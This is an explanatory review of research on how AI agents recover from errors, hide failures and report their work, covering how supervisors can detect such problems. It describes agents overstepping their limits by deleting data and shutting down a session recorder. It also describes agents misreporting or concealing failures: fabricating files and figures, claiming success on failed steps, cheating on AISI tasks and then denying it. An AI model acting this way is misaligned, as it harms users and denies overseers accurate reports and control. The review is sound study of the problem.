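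The results are more useful for showing how much the recovery rate varies with the time since the error and the type of error. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 29% of the points immediately after the error and 19% of the points 15 steps after it. None of the six agents recovered from any of the 180 points 25 steps after the error, though the two strongest models supplied only a handful of these points. By then, the screenshot showing the error had dropped out of the agent's memory, which held only the latest 20 screenshots.

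Agents mostly corrected slips such as misclicks, which show on the screen at once. Slips accounted for 33 of the 48 unaided recoveries from points immediately after an error, and none of the 48 involved a planning error. When Hu and colleagues told the agents which step had gone wrong and how, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from just over 40% of all points. Finding the error is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the agents still failed more often than not when told what it was.

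### Training agents to recover

Hu and colleagues blame the training data for such agents, which comes mostly from runs where everything goes right. To test this, they built 8,577 training examples from failed runs on other tasks. For each failure, they replayed the run to a point at or after the error and had a model attempt a repair, adding hints about what had gone wrong until a repair passed an automatic check. They then deleted the hints so the model they trained would have to find the error itself.

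They trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this way and compared it with the same model trained on an equal amount of text from successful runs.

| Version of the model | Recovery from its own failed runs | Tasks completed from a fresh start |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.35% | 9.2% |
| Trained on successful runs | 0.35% | 13.8% |
| Trained on repairs | 10.33% | 24.5% |

Training the model on repairs improved both its ordinary success and its ability to recover from errors. Training it on successful runs improved only its ordinary success, and by less. This is better evidence that learning to recover raises success than the correlations in ReInBench, because Hu and colleagues changed the training and kept the starting model the same. It isn't conclusive, because a stronger model wrote about a fifth of the repairs and some of the gain may come from imitating it. The trained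 model still didn't recover from any errors once 20 or more steps had passed.

### When a correction makes things worse

The success formula leaves out harmful corrections. Let *h* be the chance, at each step, that the agent "corrects" something that was right. The run then succeeds with probability (1 − *e*(1 − *r*) − *h*)^*n*. For the agent with a 2% error rate and a recovery rate of 0.9, one harmful correction in every 200 steps would cut success over 100 steps from 82% to about 50%.

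*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied one kind of self-correction, returning to an earlier state, and found signs that it can raise an agent's success rate. A successful return would let an agent retry from just before its error. In tests on failed tasks, retrying from that point worked better than starting over with the same number of attempts, and the advantage was greatest when the agent had few attempts left.

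Agents rarely return to an earlier state on their own. In one study, researchers pushed agents off course in the middle of tasks they had previously solved. To check whether an agent had recovered, they replayed the rest of the successful run from wherever it ended up, which can expose changes that a screenshot doesn't show. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model they tested, returned to the earlier state less than 1% of the time. Explicitly telling agents to restore that state raised the rate by about 18 percentage points on average across models, so they had at least some ability to recover that they didn't use without being told.

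Adding such a recovery routine to ordinary tasks had mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each model ran the benchmark only twice, so differences this small could be noise. Bang and colleagues also describe how an agent can make a second error while trying to undo the first. In one case, a terminal window covered the screen after the agent tried to go back, but the agent carried on as if the font menu were still open.

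### Recovery and longer tasks

Better recovery from errors is one explanation for why agents can complete longer tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this length mainly on software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The run lengths in the first table express the same idea in steps. In the model behind that table, halving either the number of errors an agent makes or the share it leaves uncorrected roughly doubles the run length. A longer horizon alone therefore can't show whether an agent makes fewer errors or corrects more of them.

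When METR introduced the measure in 2025, its researchers read runs to look for the causes. They concluded that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, as well as at using tools, reasoning and writing code. Of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 failed because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. Of 32 failed runs by o1, a later OpenAI model, only 2 failed for that reason.

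That is weak evidence about recovery, because it comes only from failed runs and o1's failures were on harder tasks. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's, and an agent that stops repeating itself only to give up has not corrected its error. Still, the nature of long tasks implies some link between recovery and longer horizons. METR describes the typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, and an agent can't finish such a task without correcting errors along the way.

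In METR's newest statement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR had already warned that its older set of tasks gave unreliable results for horizons above 16 hours. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

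Lack of feedback may be part of the reason. In 2025 METR's researchers had already noticed that agents struggled where the environment gave no clear signal of success or failure. A programming agent can run its code, see a test fail and try again, but an agent that designs an evaluation badly gets no error message.

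## What a final result hides about the run that produced it

Two agents can fail equally often and still differ in ways that matter to a supervisor. Under the success formula, an agent that makes an error in 2% of its steps and corrects 90% of them fails as often as one that makes an error in 0.2% of its steps and corrects none. The table shows how each performs over 100-step runs if conditions change.

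| | Error-prone agent | Accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 steps | 2 | 0.2 |
| Share of errors corrected | 90% | 0% |
| Runs that fail | 18% | 18% |
| Runs that fail if both agents make twice as many errors | 33% | 33% |
| Runs that fail if the error-prone agent corrects only 50% of its errors | 63% | 18% |

Suppose both agents sort folders for a team leader, and the company moves its files to a new server that ignores forbidden commands without returning an error message. The error-prone agent now often doesn't detect failed moves, so its recovery rate drops to 0.5 and it fails 63% of the time. The accurate agent never relied on error messages, so it still fails 18% of the time. Other changes would affect the two agents equally. If confusing folder names doubled both agents' error rates, each would fail 33% of the time.

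These numbers are only an illustration, since real agents correct at least some of their errors. On the new server, the team leader would quickly notice about six failures in every ten runs instead of two. But the team leader could not have predicted this from the earlier results, or used them to choose which agent to run there.

Some evidence suggests that real agents with good results differ in how they get them. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 2,614 runs in which agents built on eight different models fixed software problems, and scored the process as well as the outcome. Of the passing runs on 47 tasks, 10.7% were "lucky passes", in which the agent reached a correct result through a weak process. Brute-force trial and error and incomplete implementation accounted for 68% of these. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for one model to 23.2% for another, and the models ranked differently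 by the quality of their runs than by pass rate. A supervisor would want to know about a weak process or a high error rate before giving the agent a harder job, though the two aren't the same.

### How much 300 clean reviews prove

A long record of good results does not fully make up for not seeing the runs. Suppose the team leader reviews 300 randomly chosen runs and finds nothing bad, such as the deletion of a file that somebody needed. If such an event happened in 1% of runs, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team leader can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

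Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the highest rate of damaging runs still compatible with *n* clean reviews is about 3/*n*. An agent that completes 1,000 runs a week could cause damage in ten of them and still be consistent with the team leader's record. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean reviews.

The rule assumes that the reviewed runs are a random sample of the runs the team leader cares about. After a change of model, harness or file server, the old reviews may be of little use. The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad event. If they catch only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*dn*), so 300 clean reviews by someone who catches half of bad events give a limit of 2%. When an event leaves no trace in the final result, *d* is zero for anyone who looks only at results, and no number of clean reviews sets a limit.

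### Errors in 2,518 runs

Finding what a final result hides requires reading the whole run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs and released a selection of them as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Agents worked at a computer's command line in 1,851 runs, worked on reported problems in real software projects in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. The command-line and software runs used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

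Two annotators independently looked for the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a step as an error only if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that led away from any path to a solution. The annotators usually agreed on whether a run contained an error and where the first one was, though agreement was far from perfect. In 43% of failed runs, they found no single decisive error, even with the full record.

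Rahman and colleagues define recovery as solving the task after making an error. By this definition, agents recovered in 30.5% of the roughly 1,120 runs with an identifiable first error. That figure isn't comparable with the 51.7% in Duan and colleagues' data, where a corrected error counts as a recovery even if the agent later fails the task.

In 38.5% of the runs with a first error, the agent never acknowledged the error in its reasoning. Agents that did acknowledge it had usually just received an error message. Without one, agents caught the error in only about one run in seven. AI models made these judgements about the agents' reasoning, and Rahman and colleagues describe the findings on recovery and noticing as directional. Their full "failure signature", in which the agent fails, never notices its error and carries on, appeared in only 13.7% of these runs, so unnoticed errors are not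 how most runs fail.

Reading the last few lines of a run is a poor way to find out whether it went well. In about 84% of failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct. For example, an agent might file an invoice under the wrong year and then finish by correctly listing the contents of the folder. The 84% partly reflects how agents tend to finish, because a step that only reads something could not count as an error under the annotators' definition. It also doesn't measure how many supervisors the finished work would have fooled.

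Errors also came in bursts. On software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On command-line tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Runs that contained errors averaged 2.8 wrong steps on software tasks and 7.5 on command-line tasks, but a result of "fail" doesn't show how many errors the agent made.

Many of the later errors followed from earlier ones. An AI model classified 58% of errors in the first third of a run as fresh, compared with 39% in the last third. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all errors but only 24% of first errors, whereas reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first errors. A supervisor who starts at the end of a failed run will probably see commands that don't work and may conclude that the agent is bad at writing commands, when the cause is more likely to be a false belief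 or a bad plan from much earlier.

#### Why agents could miss their errors and still succeed

On software tasks, the agents' reasoning overlooked the first error in 76% of cases, yet the agents solved 72% of the tasks. On command-line tasks, they usually noticed the error but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback from the environment.

Software projects often have tests. If an agent edits the wrong function, a test fails, and the agent edits something else. It can repeat this until the test passes without working out what it got wrong at the start. The test shows both that a problem exists and that the repair worked. Many command-line tasks have no comparable check, so an agent may realise that it has set up a program incorrectly but have no reliable way to tell whether its next attempt is better.

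Within each kind of task, noticing the error made almost no difference. In a breakdown with slightly different totals, agents on software tasks succeeded 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed their error. On command-line tasks, they succeeded 18% of the time when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not. This fits the explanation that tests largely account for the higher success rate on software tasks. But nobody removed the tests to check, and the two kinds of task differ in other ways. Some of the errors in the successful software runs may also have been less serious.

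If the explanation is right, software agents resemble the error-prone agent in the table. Their recovery rate depends partly on tests that other people wrote. A supervisor who sees only a list of successful repairs could easily credit the agent alone for them, and then be surprised when it does badly in a project with few tests.

### From the error at step 2 to the message at step 23

A supervisor watching a run can react to an error only once it becomes visible, which may be long after it happened. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied command-line coding agents, using seven models from 2025 in three harnesses. An AI model drafted annotations for 1,184 failed runs, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels. These labels marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the reviewers saw no successful recovery, and the first visible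 sign that something was wrong.

In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website in a code repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | The agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without any output, and the agent took the silence as success. |
| 6 | The agent tried to set up the repository and started on the website. Zhao and colleagues marked this as the point of no return. |
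| 7 to 22 | The agent wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. No error message appeared. |
| 23 | The agent tried to add the pages to the repository, and Git replied that the folder was not a repository. |

For 21 steps, a person watching the screen would have seen an agent making steady progress on a website. An alert for error messages would have gone off at step 23, after the agent had written the whole site.

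Most gaps were shorter than this one. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Across all the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no return around step 12, and the first visible sign around step 16. A supervisor who waits for a visible sign will therefore often intervene after the agent can no longer recover. The median gap between the error and the point of no return was only one step, which is less than the gap between steps 7 and 12 because the median difference need not equal the difference between two medians. But 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

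Zhao and colleagues use "point of no return" for the point after which they saw no successful recovery. They do not say that recovery was impossible. In the website case, a person who understood the message at step 23 could probably have moved the finished pages into the repository within a few minutes. The measurements show how late these agents' errors became visible, but a supervisor who steps in late may still be able to help.

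Some errors are visible only to someone who knows what the task required, because an agent that competently builds the wrong thing otherwise looks just like one that builds the right thing. Zhao and colleagues showed a separate AI model the opening part of various runs and asked whether each run had passed the point of no return. The model identified 18.2% of the runs that had done so when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also knew the main requirements. For errors in which the agent ignored a requirement, the share rose from 3% to 22%.

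Of 610 successful runs, 71% included at least one error from which the agent recovered, so a supervisor who saw only the results would have missed errors in more than 400 of them. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, at 74% and 72%. But before the point of no return, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. A supervisor who checked only whether error messages had appeared would therefore have learned little about which runs were going to fail. The supervisor would also have needed to know what the agent did next.

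The findings of Zhao and colleagues agree well with those of Rahman and colleagues, but the two sets of findings are not fully independent. Both groups took many of their runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer, and most of the models are the same. Newer agents may well notice more of their errors and notice them sooner.

### Harm in runs that succeeded

A passing result can also hide damage unrelated to the task. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent was building a software project when it got the message "No space left on device". To free space, it cleared the largest directory it could find. The run counted as solved, but the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the agent had destroyed weeks of computation.

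Each of these steps makes sense if only the build matters. The agent received a clear error message, understood it correctly and got past the problem without help. By most measures, this is a successful recovery. But the agent wrongly assumed that nobody needed the contents of the directory, and that mistake produced no error message.

The final check didn't reveal the loss because it tested only the project, and the experiment was not part of the project. Whoever wrote the check would have had to foresee that an agent building software might delete somebody's research. They could add a test for that directory now, but the next agent might delete a different one. Checks of the result cover only what someone thought to list, and an agent with broad access can damage many things that nobody listed.

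Rahman and colleagues looked for similar cases in all their runs, including the solved ones. They used a keyword search to find suspicious actions and then had an AI model judge each one in the context of the whole run. The model flagged 65 actions as unsafe, most commonly overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk.

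Many of these actions came late in long runs, when agents were low on space and cleared files or freed other resources to keep going. One agent deleted software packages from its own environment. Another shut down the process that was recording its session, and its task still counted as solved. Rahman and colleagues do not suggest that it was trying to avoid scrutiny, but a supervisor would have had an incomplete record of what happened.

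Such actions were rare in solved runs. About 1,150 of the 2,518 runs were solved, and between 3 and 14 of those (0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which AI model did the judging. At the lower rate, someone who read 300 randomly chosen solved runs in full, and could recognise any destructive action, would still have nearly an even chance of finding none.

An ordinary review would probably be less thorough than that. Rahman and colleagues found that a simple search for text patterns would have missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions. If a company used such a search for its 300 reviews, a clean record would rule out only rates above about 4%, instead of 1%. Human annotators read the runs carefully, but they labeled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps because they were recording whether each step helped or hindered the task. An unsafe action such as clearing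 a directory can still help finish a build.

The rates are uncertain. The two AI judges disagreed most about safety, and no human labels resolved their disagreement. The agents were also working on benchmark tasks, where deleting a directory usually hurts nobody. In a real company, agents might be more cautious, but they could also do more damage. The audit is better evidence that an agent can succeed at a task while acting unsafely than it is of how often this happens.

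Damage can also be in the work the supervisor asked for. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, had agents write or repair code with known security problems. Across 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed the available functional checks but still had a security flaw. In one task, the original program built a command from a user's input and ran it, so an attacker could run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the unsafe command in place. The code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

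All the agents in that study used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now very old model, so the 170 cases are weak evidence of how often current agents do this. But a better model would not change what the tests covered. A test with harmless inputs gives the same result for a secure program and an insecure one, so someone who sees only that the tests passed cannot tell whether the program is secure.

### Proofs that a computer can check

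Mathematics is the best case for judging an agent by its result. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and unlike a software test, it covers the whole proof. If an agent produces a proof that passes, the theorem it states is true. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem holds does not need to see the run, whether the agent found the proof at once or after correcting thousands of errors.

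Someone still has to check that the formal theorem is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any "natural numbers", but in Lean these include zero. Lean accepts the resulting statement as well-formed even though it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

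People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because an agent can prove it and the checker will accept the proof. This risk came up when OpenAI used AI to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking whether its formal definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

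*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question is whether the theorem it proves is the one announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

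Sometimes the gap between the checked theorem and the announced one is larger. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems have such code, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader told that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

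Once someone has confirmed the statement, the result shows whether the theorem is true, but not what else the agent or its code did. The Xena post describes looking at Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request, and running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all the files on a computer.

Douglas and colleagues also objected that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier research on which its construction rests. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar dispute over a proof that OpenAI released in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which model the flow of fluids. A large group of agents had produced a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines for a version of the equations with an added force. Critics questioned both the credit and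 whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

A proof checker cannot detect missing credit, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. The Yang–Mills committee was able to raise the issue by comparing the submission with earlier research. That comparison can show that a source is missing, but not why. The model might have used a known construction without identifying it as existing work, or a person might have left out a source that the model had recorded. Finding out which happened would require a record of how the proof was made.

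## What agents notice about their errors and what they report

When an agent finishes a run, it usually writes a short summary for its supervisor. Many supervisors see only the summary and the result, because reading the whole run takes far longer. For example, an agent that has sorted the shared folder might write, "I sorted all 400 files by the date in each document."

An error can be missing from an agent's report for three reasons. The agent may never have noticed it, as when it misreads the date on an invoice. It may have noticed the error but left it out, as when it copies a locked budget spreadsheet into the 2025 subfolder and doesn't mention that there are now two versions. Or it may have concealed the error, as when it can't open 30 damaged files, guesses their years, and writes that it used the date in each document.

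The remedy depends on why the agent didn't report the error. Asking for a fuller summary won't reveal an error the agent never noticed, so someone else has to find it. If the agent noticed the error and merely left it out, asking may be enough. If the agent conceals errors, the supervisor needs a record that the agent did not write.

Nobody can observe directly what an agent notices. Researchers infer it from whether the agent's later text or actions respond to the error.

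| | What the record of the run contains | What the summary contains | A useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never noticed | No response to the error | Nothing about it, or a false statement that fits what the agent had seen | Plant a known error and see whether the agent reacts |
| Left out | A response, such as a different command | Nothing false, but no mention of the error | Ask the agent to list any problems |
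| Concealed | An error message or a response to one | A statement that the record contradicts | Keep the facts the same and give the agent a reason to mislead |

Concealment in this sense requires only that the agent had the information and reported something else, whether or not a model can intend to deceive.

### Faults with and without an error message

How often agents notice a fault depends heavily on whether it comes with an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. In most trials, the test software caused one fault during the run, and the tools then worked normally. Three of the four types of fault produced an explicit error: a tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it. In the fourth, the tool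 seemed to work but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred. An AI judge that didn't know whether there had been a fault read the tool's result and what the agent wrote next, then decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. A person also coded 92 of the trials, and the judge and the person agreed on 86% of them.

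| Fault | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| None, and the tool worked | 26.8% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% |

Agents seemed to notice a problem in 91.3% of trials with the three faults that gave an explicit error, and in 58.8% of trials with wrong values. The second figure probably overstates how many wrong values they noticed, because they also seemed to see a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. If such false alarms were equally common in the other trials, the agents noticed about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the explicit errors.

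Agents noticed the three explicit errors almost equally often, even though the errors required different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content a tool returns. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that agents rarely caught their own errors without a message.

A wrong value did little visible damage. The simulated system ended in the expected state in 60% of these trials, close to the 63% agreement between two runs with no fault. But when an agent only reads a wrong value, the error changes what the agent tells the user and leaves the system as it was, so a supervisor who inspected the system would find nothing wrong.

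Kraishan also compared three "reasoning" models, which deliberate at length before they act, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. The gap in noticing was clear only for the Qwen pair, and three pairs are too few for a general claim about reasoning models. Kraishan counted an agent as not noticing a fault if it wrote nothing about it, so some of the gap could be a difference in what the models wrote.

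Kraishan instructed one pair of Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points in one model and 2.5 in the other, but neither change was statistically significant. Earlier research had found that a short warning helped when a model judged a single tool output on request. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may be less effective when the agent is also carrying out a plan.

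### What users hear after an empty search

Kraishan caused these faults on purpose, but commercial services also produce similar ones. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for searching people's job records. A search for "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people. The same search for "vice_president", a term the service doesn't use, returned nobody, but the service reported success both times. An agent that receives the empty result cannot tell whether nobody matched or the service didn't recognize the term.

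Li and colleagues connected twelve models to services like this and asked them questions in ordinary English. In 94 of 192 complete runs, the agent got an empty result. It tried another search term in only 11 of those runs and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent falsely told the user that no records matched, and in 28% it did so without hedging. In 12% it invented a figure. One agent answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" after its search returned nothing.

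In most of the false negatives, the agents seem not to have noticed an error. They saw that the result was empty and took it at face value. The invented figures are harder to excuse, because the agent knew that its search had found no number and gave one anyway without saying where it came from. Most answers contained some hedge, but a hedge leaves the user to resolve a doubt with less information than the agent had.

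Li and colleagues left the agents unchanged and added the accepted terms to the machine-readable description of the service. Failures on the worst search field fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. They are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services, and the agent tests covered only a few vendors.

### Summaries, fallbacks and substitutes

A summary has to leave things out. A run of 300 steps might include a dozen retries and several corrected errors, and a summary that listed them all would be almost as tiring to read as the log. It makes sense to omit corrected errors because they no longer affect the result. Supervisors often prefer this, and the team leader doesn't need to hear about a file path that the agent mistyped and then fixed. But an agent that leaves out whatever no longer matters to the task will also leave out the lock it removed to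 move the spreadsheet. That omission matters because of the auditors, whom the agent knows nothing about.

An error can also disappear before the agent starts its summary. Programs often have a fallback, a substitute method for when the normal one fails. Suppose the agent writes a script that sorts files by the date in each one, or by the date of last modification if it can't find one. The script gives every file a year and finishes without an error message. But if it can't find the date in a 2023 invoice that someone rescanned last month, it puts the invoice in the 2026 subfolder.

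The fallback is reasonable programming, but it hides an error that would otherwise have stopped the script. The agent may not know which files the error affected, so its summary can accurately describe everything it saw and still be wrong. The script could have kept a list of the files for which it used the fallback with almost no extra work, just as some computer memory counts the errors it corrects.

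Agents also replace a user's request with a different one. Li and colleagues asked an agent for certified pre-owned cars, but the description of the service it used mentioned only "used or new" cars. In all 23 attempts, the agent searched for used cars. The results looked plausible, but the search was broader than the user had requested.

In some experiments, agents clearly received a warning but left it out of their answer. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue ignored one condition and returned a wrong count. The harness ran extra queries, found that the count could not be right, and warned the agent. Agents still reported the count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning.

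The agents had registered the warning, since their stated confidence fell to 0.43, from 1.00 in runs without a fault. But they mentioned the warning in only 40% of their wrong answers, so in the other 60% the user got a number without being told the reason to doubt it.

Dip and colleagues found that much of this came from a habit of always giving a number. When the instructions allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, although one model still gave wrong answers 59% of the time. Allowing that answer without a warning made almost no difference. The agents could therefore use what they had noticed, but many did so only when the instructions allowed an incomplete answer.

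### Failed steps that agents reported as complete

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested what agents report when they can't do what the user asked. They use the term "agentic upward deception" for a mismatch between an agent's run and its final report. Let Φ be 1 if the evidence shows that the agent achieved the goal *g*, and 0 if it does not. If τ is the full run and *R* is the report, upward deception occurs when

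Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*)

Since Φ can only be 0 or 1, this means that the report shows success and the run shows failure.

Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something ordinary went wrong and the user never encouraged the agent to lie.

| What went wrong | Runs in which the agent did not disclose it (average) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
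| The file did not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55.0% to 90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similar one nearby | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90.0% |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% | 30.0% to 97.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

In some of the download tasks, the agent made up a file and presented it as the one the user had requested. This happened in 22% of runs when there was no download tool and in 45% when the file did not exist. Guo and colleagues counted the agent as honest if its answer or the file itself contained any hint that the content was synthetic.

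The definition compares only the report and the run, so an agent that never noticed the problem would also meet it. In many of these tasks, though, the agents probably did notice, because the broken tools returned error messages and the records of some runs contain lines such as "Dose found: None" shortly before the agent reported a specific dose. When the file merely lacked the answer, some agents may have believed they had found it.

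It is harder to tell how much of this was concealment rather than omission. Guo and colleagues changed the instructions for three of the models that misreported most. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did not disclose the problem, before and after each change.

| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the required answer format | 87.5% to 47.5% | 95.0% to 72.5% | 87.5% to 52.5% |
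| Dropped the follow-up task | 90.0% to 70.0% | 90.0% to 76.3% | 62.5% to 60.0% |
| Told the agent not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% to 25.0% | 83.3% to 50.0% | 77.5% to 30.0% |

An agent that has to pick one option from a list has no obvious place to add that it could not open the file, and a follow-up task gives it something else to write about. The disclosures that reappeared after these changes seem to have been simply omitted before, and a supervisor could get many of them by leaving room for problems in the report and asking for them. But even when explicitly asked, the agents hid or left out the problem in a quarter to a half of runs.

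All these experiments concern problems the agent did not solve. They don't measure how often agents mention errors they corrected, and the weak form of the trade-off between self-correction and supervision depends on that rate. But agents that often fail to mention problems that spoil their answers seem unlikely to mention ones they have fixed.

### The same facts with a reason to mislead

The 11 models are now old. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones and separated concealment from ignorance more cleanly. Each of its 1,532 tasks had two versions with the same facts and tools. The neutral version contained routine instructions, and the other added an inducement to mislead: pressure, an incentive, a conflict between goals, or an opportunity such as weak checking. Where a tool failed, it returned the same explicit error message in both versions. If an agent misreports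 more often in the version with the inducement, it can't be because the failure was harder to see.

The table gives the share of runs in which one model from each developer misled the user.

| Model | Tool tasks, neutral | Tool tasks, with inducement | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, with inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
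| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 54.8% | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% | 80.6% | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% | 27.1% | 33.1% | 94.0% |

In the long tasks, new facts arrived partway through, and the agent had to correct its earlier records or decisions. These tasks come closest to requiring an agent to admit its own mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of concealment than the tool tasks because an agent might have lost track of an earlier record. An AI judge, Claude Fable 5, classified the runs, and its classifications matched those of a panel of volunteers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

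A supervisor who tests an agent only under neutral conditions could be badly misled. Grok 4.5 had one of the lowest rates in the neutral long tasks and the highest with an inducement. Blatant inducements did not necessarily work best. When Xu and colleagues combined all four inducements in the same tasks, Claude Opus 5 misled the user in 19.3% of runs, compared with 58.7% with a single inducement, because it refused to go along much more often.

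In the tool tasks, even the opportunity created by weak checking raised the rate for every model. People who check an agent's work less might therefore also get less honest reports from it, which could make the loss of visibility worse. But the agents in these tasks were told that the checking was weak, and agents at work may not know how closely anyone reads their output.

### Whether agents admit it, and how often they cheat

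Another way to separate omission from concealment is to ask the agent afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules and used an automated monitor to look for violations. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). The monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

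At least some of these models had recognised the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview made exceptions for itself and treated them as acceptable. A denial from a model that considers its exception legitimate isn't quite a lie, but it leaves the supervisor just as uninformed.

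Concealment also occurs outside tests. Xu and colleagues cite a user of the coding platform Replit who reported in 2025 that its agent had deleted a production database without permission and fabricated data and test results to hide failures. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn partly from capability evaluations, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. In 5 cases, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. It never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its transcripts or logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of these cases. However, the collection can include only incidents that somebody discovered, so it would miss any successful cover-up.

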